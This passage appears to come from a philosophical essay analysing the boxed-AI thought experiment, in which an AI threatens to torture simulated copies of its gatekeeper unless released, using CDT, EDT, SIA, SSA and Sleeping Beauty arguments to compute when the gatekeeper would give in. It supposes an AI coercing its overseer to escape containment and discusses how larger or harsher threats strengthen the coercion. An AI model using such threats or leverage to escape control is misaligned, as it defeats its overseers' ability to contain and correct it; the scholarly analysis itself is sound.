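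An AI that expects to make more threats might still carry this one out for the sake of its reputation. If it loses one unit of whatever it values by carrying out the torture and would gain a thousand by escaping, the torture is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a later escape by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Reputation is a weaker motive for a boxed AI than for a kidnapper, though, because the original gatekeeper sees none of the torture and the copies can't tell anyone outside. To build a reputation, the AI would have to survive the refusal and leave records that its operators could read and believe, and operators who read such records would probably erase it. The AI may instead have bound itself in advance to carry out the threat, but the gatekeeper usually has no better evidence of that than of the copies.

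### An AI known to be honest

Armstrong's edit about a trustworthy AI removes all these doubts. One commenter objected that nobody could be certain an AI was honest while it was behaving so badly. An engineer who tried to build a harmless AI and finds it threatening torture has learned that the design is flawed, and the flaw may also affect the AI's honesty.

The AI's honesty would also be evidence about L. A commenter pointed out that a perfectly honest AI with good intentions could get out more easily by promising to be benevolent. If it makes threats instead, it probably can't truthfully make that promise. Armstrong's edit therefore gives the gatekeeper more reason to fear both the torture and the release.

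### Whether giving in would spare the copies

The gatekeeper may also doubt that the AI would spare the copies that obey it. Several commenters expected an AI this cruel to torture or kill the copies whether or not they obeyed. Because q concerns only what happens to copies that refuse, it does not include this doubt.

Let m be the probability that an AI that tortures copies for refusing to release it also tortures those who comply. Giving in then reduces a copy's expected torture by only (1 − m)T. If m is 50%, the AI needs twice as many copies to make an equally strong threat.

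The size of m depends on why the AI would torture anyone. If it wants to keep its word, m is close to zero. If it is cruel, m is close to 1, and L is larger too, because the AI would be free to torture everyone else. An AI that cares only about escaping would spare the copies that obey, but it would probably also spare those that refuse. The threat is therefore strongest when the AI is honest.

### How much doubt is enough

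Suppose that q is 1%, m is zero, and the gatekeeper is impartial and doubts only whether the copies exist. Either the AI is bluffing and there are no copies, or a million perfect copies are already running and the AI will torture those that refuse to release it. If he is the original and releases the AI, he causes the damage L in either case.

The gatekeeper's decision now depends on whether he uses CDT or EDT and whether he uses SIA or SSA. SIA raises the threat's probability because the threat involves more people in his situation, while SSA leaves it at 1%.

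With CDT and SIA, he gives the bluff a weight of 0.99 × 1 and the genuine threat a weight of 0.01 × 1,000,001. The original's share of these weights is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, and the copies' share is 10,000. He is therefore 10,000 times as likely to be a copy as to be the original. CDT counts only what his own answer causes, so he should release the AI if

10,000 × T > L

With EDT and SSA, there is a 1% chance that the threat is genuine. If he refuses, everyone refuses, and the AI tortures a million people if it isn't bluffing. If he releases it, so does the original. He should release it if

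0.01 × 1,000,000 × T > L

which is the same condition.

With EDT and SIA, the probability that the threat is genuine is 10,000.01/10,001, or about 99.99%, and he still counts a million people's torture. He should release the AI if

0.9999 × 1,000,000 × T > L

With CDT and SSA, he is about 1% likely to be a copy and 99% likely to be the original, and he counts only the effect of his own answer. He should release the AI if

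0.01 × T > 0.99 × L

The last column of the table shows how much disbelief he needs in the running example, where L is 1,000.

| Pairing | Releases the AI if L is below | Verdict if L = 1,000 | Verdict if L = 100,000 | If L = 1,000, refuses when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 10,000 | Release | Refuse | 0.1% |
| EDT with SSA | 10,000 | Release | Refuse | 0.1% |
| EDT with SIA | About 1,000,000 | Release | Release | About 1 in a billion |
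| CDT with SSA | About 0.01 | Refuse | Refuse | About 99.9% |

The first two pairings agree because each counts the million copies once. Under SIA, the gatekeeper uses their number to work out how likely he is to be a copy, and under CDT he considers only one person's torture. Under SSA, he ignores their number when setting the probability of the threat, but under EDT he adds up all their suffering. With EDT and SIA he counts the copies twice, in the probability and in the stakes, and with CDT and SSA he never counts them. An updateless gatekeeper also has a threshold of 10,000 if the AI threatens everyone alike, since he compares qNT with L.

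EDT with SIA is also the only pairing whose threshold depends much on which part of the threat he doubts. Suppose he is 10% confident that the copies exist and 10% confident that, if they do, the AI will torture those that refuse, so q is still 1%. SIA makes him almost certain that the copies exist, but it gives equal weight to copies that face torture and copies that don't, so he remains only 10% confident about the torture. His threshold falls from about 1,000,000 to about 100,000, while the other thresholds stay at 10,000 and about 0.01. A gatekeeper who accepts EDT and SIA should therefore spend more effort on why the AI would torture anyone than on whether it could copy him.

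### The same pairings in Sleeping Beauty

In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) found the same pattern in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. When she wakes, her credences under Briggs's Thirder Rule match those under SIA, and her credences under the Halfer Rule match those under SSA.

Briggs tests the pairings with Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had devised one that works against a halfer who follows CDT. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins her $15 on tails and loses her $15 on heads. At each waking, he offers another that wins her $10 on heads and loses her $10 on tails. He adds a few cents to make each bet slightly favourable. She regards both as bets on a fair coin and accepts. After heads, she loses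 $15 and wins back $10. After tails, she wins $15 but loses $10 twice. She loses about $5 either way. A halfer who follows EDT declines the second bet because she realises that if she accepts it at one waking, she will accept it at the other.

For a thirder who follows EDT, Briggs constructs a different pair of bets. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the bet at each waking loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. When Beauty wakes, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and expects to win the $5 twice if the coin landed tails. A two-thirds chance of winning $10 balances a one-third chance of losing $20, so she accepts for the added cents. She again loses about $5 however the coin lands. At each waking she risks $20 to win $5, which matches the 4:1 odds that the forum post *Operationalizing FDT* gives as the result of counting the wakings twice.

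Briggs proves that in the Sleeping Beauty problem, neither a thirder who follows CDT nor a halfer who follows EDT is vulnerable to a Dutch book, provided that they bet the same way at indistinguishable wakings and that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin. But each of Beauty's bets pays the same at every waking, whereas the original gatekeeper's answer and a simulated copy's answer cause different kinds of harm.

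A more general result covers such cases. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies games whose single player may not know which point she has reached. An impartial gatekeeper and his copies can count as one such player, because they all want the same things. The earlier theorem about causal agents who use SIA has a counterpart for EDT, which the paper reports from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) and by which an evidential agent with the halfer's beliefs has no reason to depart from the strategy that looks best in advance. If such an agent has no reason to depart from a given strategy, neither does a causal thirder.

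The reverse is not always true. In one of their games, a causal thirder can be content with a strategy worth 0 when the best strategy is worth 1.25. She could do better only by acting differently at two points, but under CDT she considers changing only one at a time.

The gatekeeper can't get stuck in this way if the copies already exist. If he and every copy refuse with probability x, the expected harm, judged in advance, is

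(1 − x) × L + x × q × N × T

The harm is linear in x, so unless L equals qNT, it is lowest either when everyone always refuses or when everyone always releases. Neither of the agreeing pairings can settle on any other policy. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, likewise finds that when payoffs add up, causal thirders always maximize their expected payoff as judged in advance, while causal halfers sometimes don't.

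Armstrong (2011) later proposed anthropic decision theory to avoid choosing between SIA and SSA. Under this theory, an agent tries to find the right decision without first working out how likely he is to be each person. He relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one agent's decision relates to others' decisions. An impartial gatekeeper who links his answer to his copies' answers compares qNT with L, so his threshold is again 10,000. Armstrong claims that following the theory brings certain gains, but not that it is the ideal decision theory.

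### Whether counting twice is a mistake

The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an evidential agent may accept SIA despite the Dutch book. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then when she wakes she has good reason to think the coin landed tails, and the second bet is worth taking regardless of what she did on Sunday. The post also argues against choosing beliefs to suit a decision theory. SIA and SSA are views about what the world is probably like, and someone unsure whether to follow CDT or EDT shouldn't have to adjust those views whenever her opinion of the two theories changes.

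According to the *post*, the objections also assume that the agent cares about others in her situation as much as about herself. The gatekeeper's case supports this. A self-interested gatekeeper whose copies already exist ignores their suffering, so EDT gives him no reason to count them a second time. His threshold is 10,000 with SIA and about 0.01 with SSA, under both CDT and EDT. EDT with SSA therefore matches CDT with SIA only for someone who cares about the copies.

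The defence is persuasive about belief, but it leaves an impartial gatekeeper preferring one choice before he reads the threat and another afterwards. If L is 100,000 and q is 1%, a gatekeeper who accepts EDT and SIA would commit beforehand to refusing, since the expected torture is only 10,000. If he hasn't committed, he releases the AI when he reads the threat. Updateless theorists and their critics disagree about whether he should still be guided by his earlier view, and so about whether this change is a fault.

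Halfers also disagree among themselves. Under Briggs's Halfer Rule, a gatekeeper who learns that he is the original keeps his credence in the threat at 1%. Under David Lewis's version, it falls almost to zero, which is the awkward consequence of SSA in the nine-copy case. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against Lewis's version by supposing that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a credence of one half. When the experimenters wake her, she learns that today is a day on which they wake her, and this should lower her credence in heads.

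### Threatening more copies

Some commenters compared the AI's threat to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh losing the wallet. If you doubt him, he can compensate by threatening even greater harm.

Under every pairing except CDT with SSA, the AI can overcome modest doubt by claiming more copies, if the larger claim doesn't make the gatekeeper more doubtful. Suppose he lowers q from 1% to one in a million, with L at 1,000. The AI then has to claim more than a billion copies under CDT with SIA or EDT with SSA, but only about 32,000 under EDT with SIA. Vice's AI claims a trillion. Even if its release would kill everyone, with L at 3.2 million as before, a gatekeeper who accepts CDT with SIA or EDT with SSA should refuse only if he puts q below about one in 300,000. What he knows about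 the AI's hardware may justify that much doubt, but a general suspicion that it is bluffing does not.

Under CDT with SSA, claiming more copies barely helps the AI, because the gatekeeper's probability of being a copy can't exceed q. But the AI can still threaten each copy with something worse. If q is 1% and L is 1,000, he releases the AI once T exceeds 99,000, or about 99 million years of torture if badness grows in proportion to time.

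One proposed answer to the mugger is that credence in a threat should fall at least as fast as the claimed number of victims grows, because very few people can decide the fate of so many. Under CDT with SIA or EDT with SSA, this would stop the AI from gaining by claiming more victims. Under EDT with SIA, however, the gatekeeper's credence would have to fall with the square of the number.
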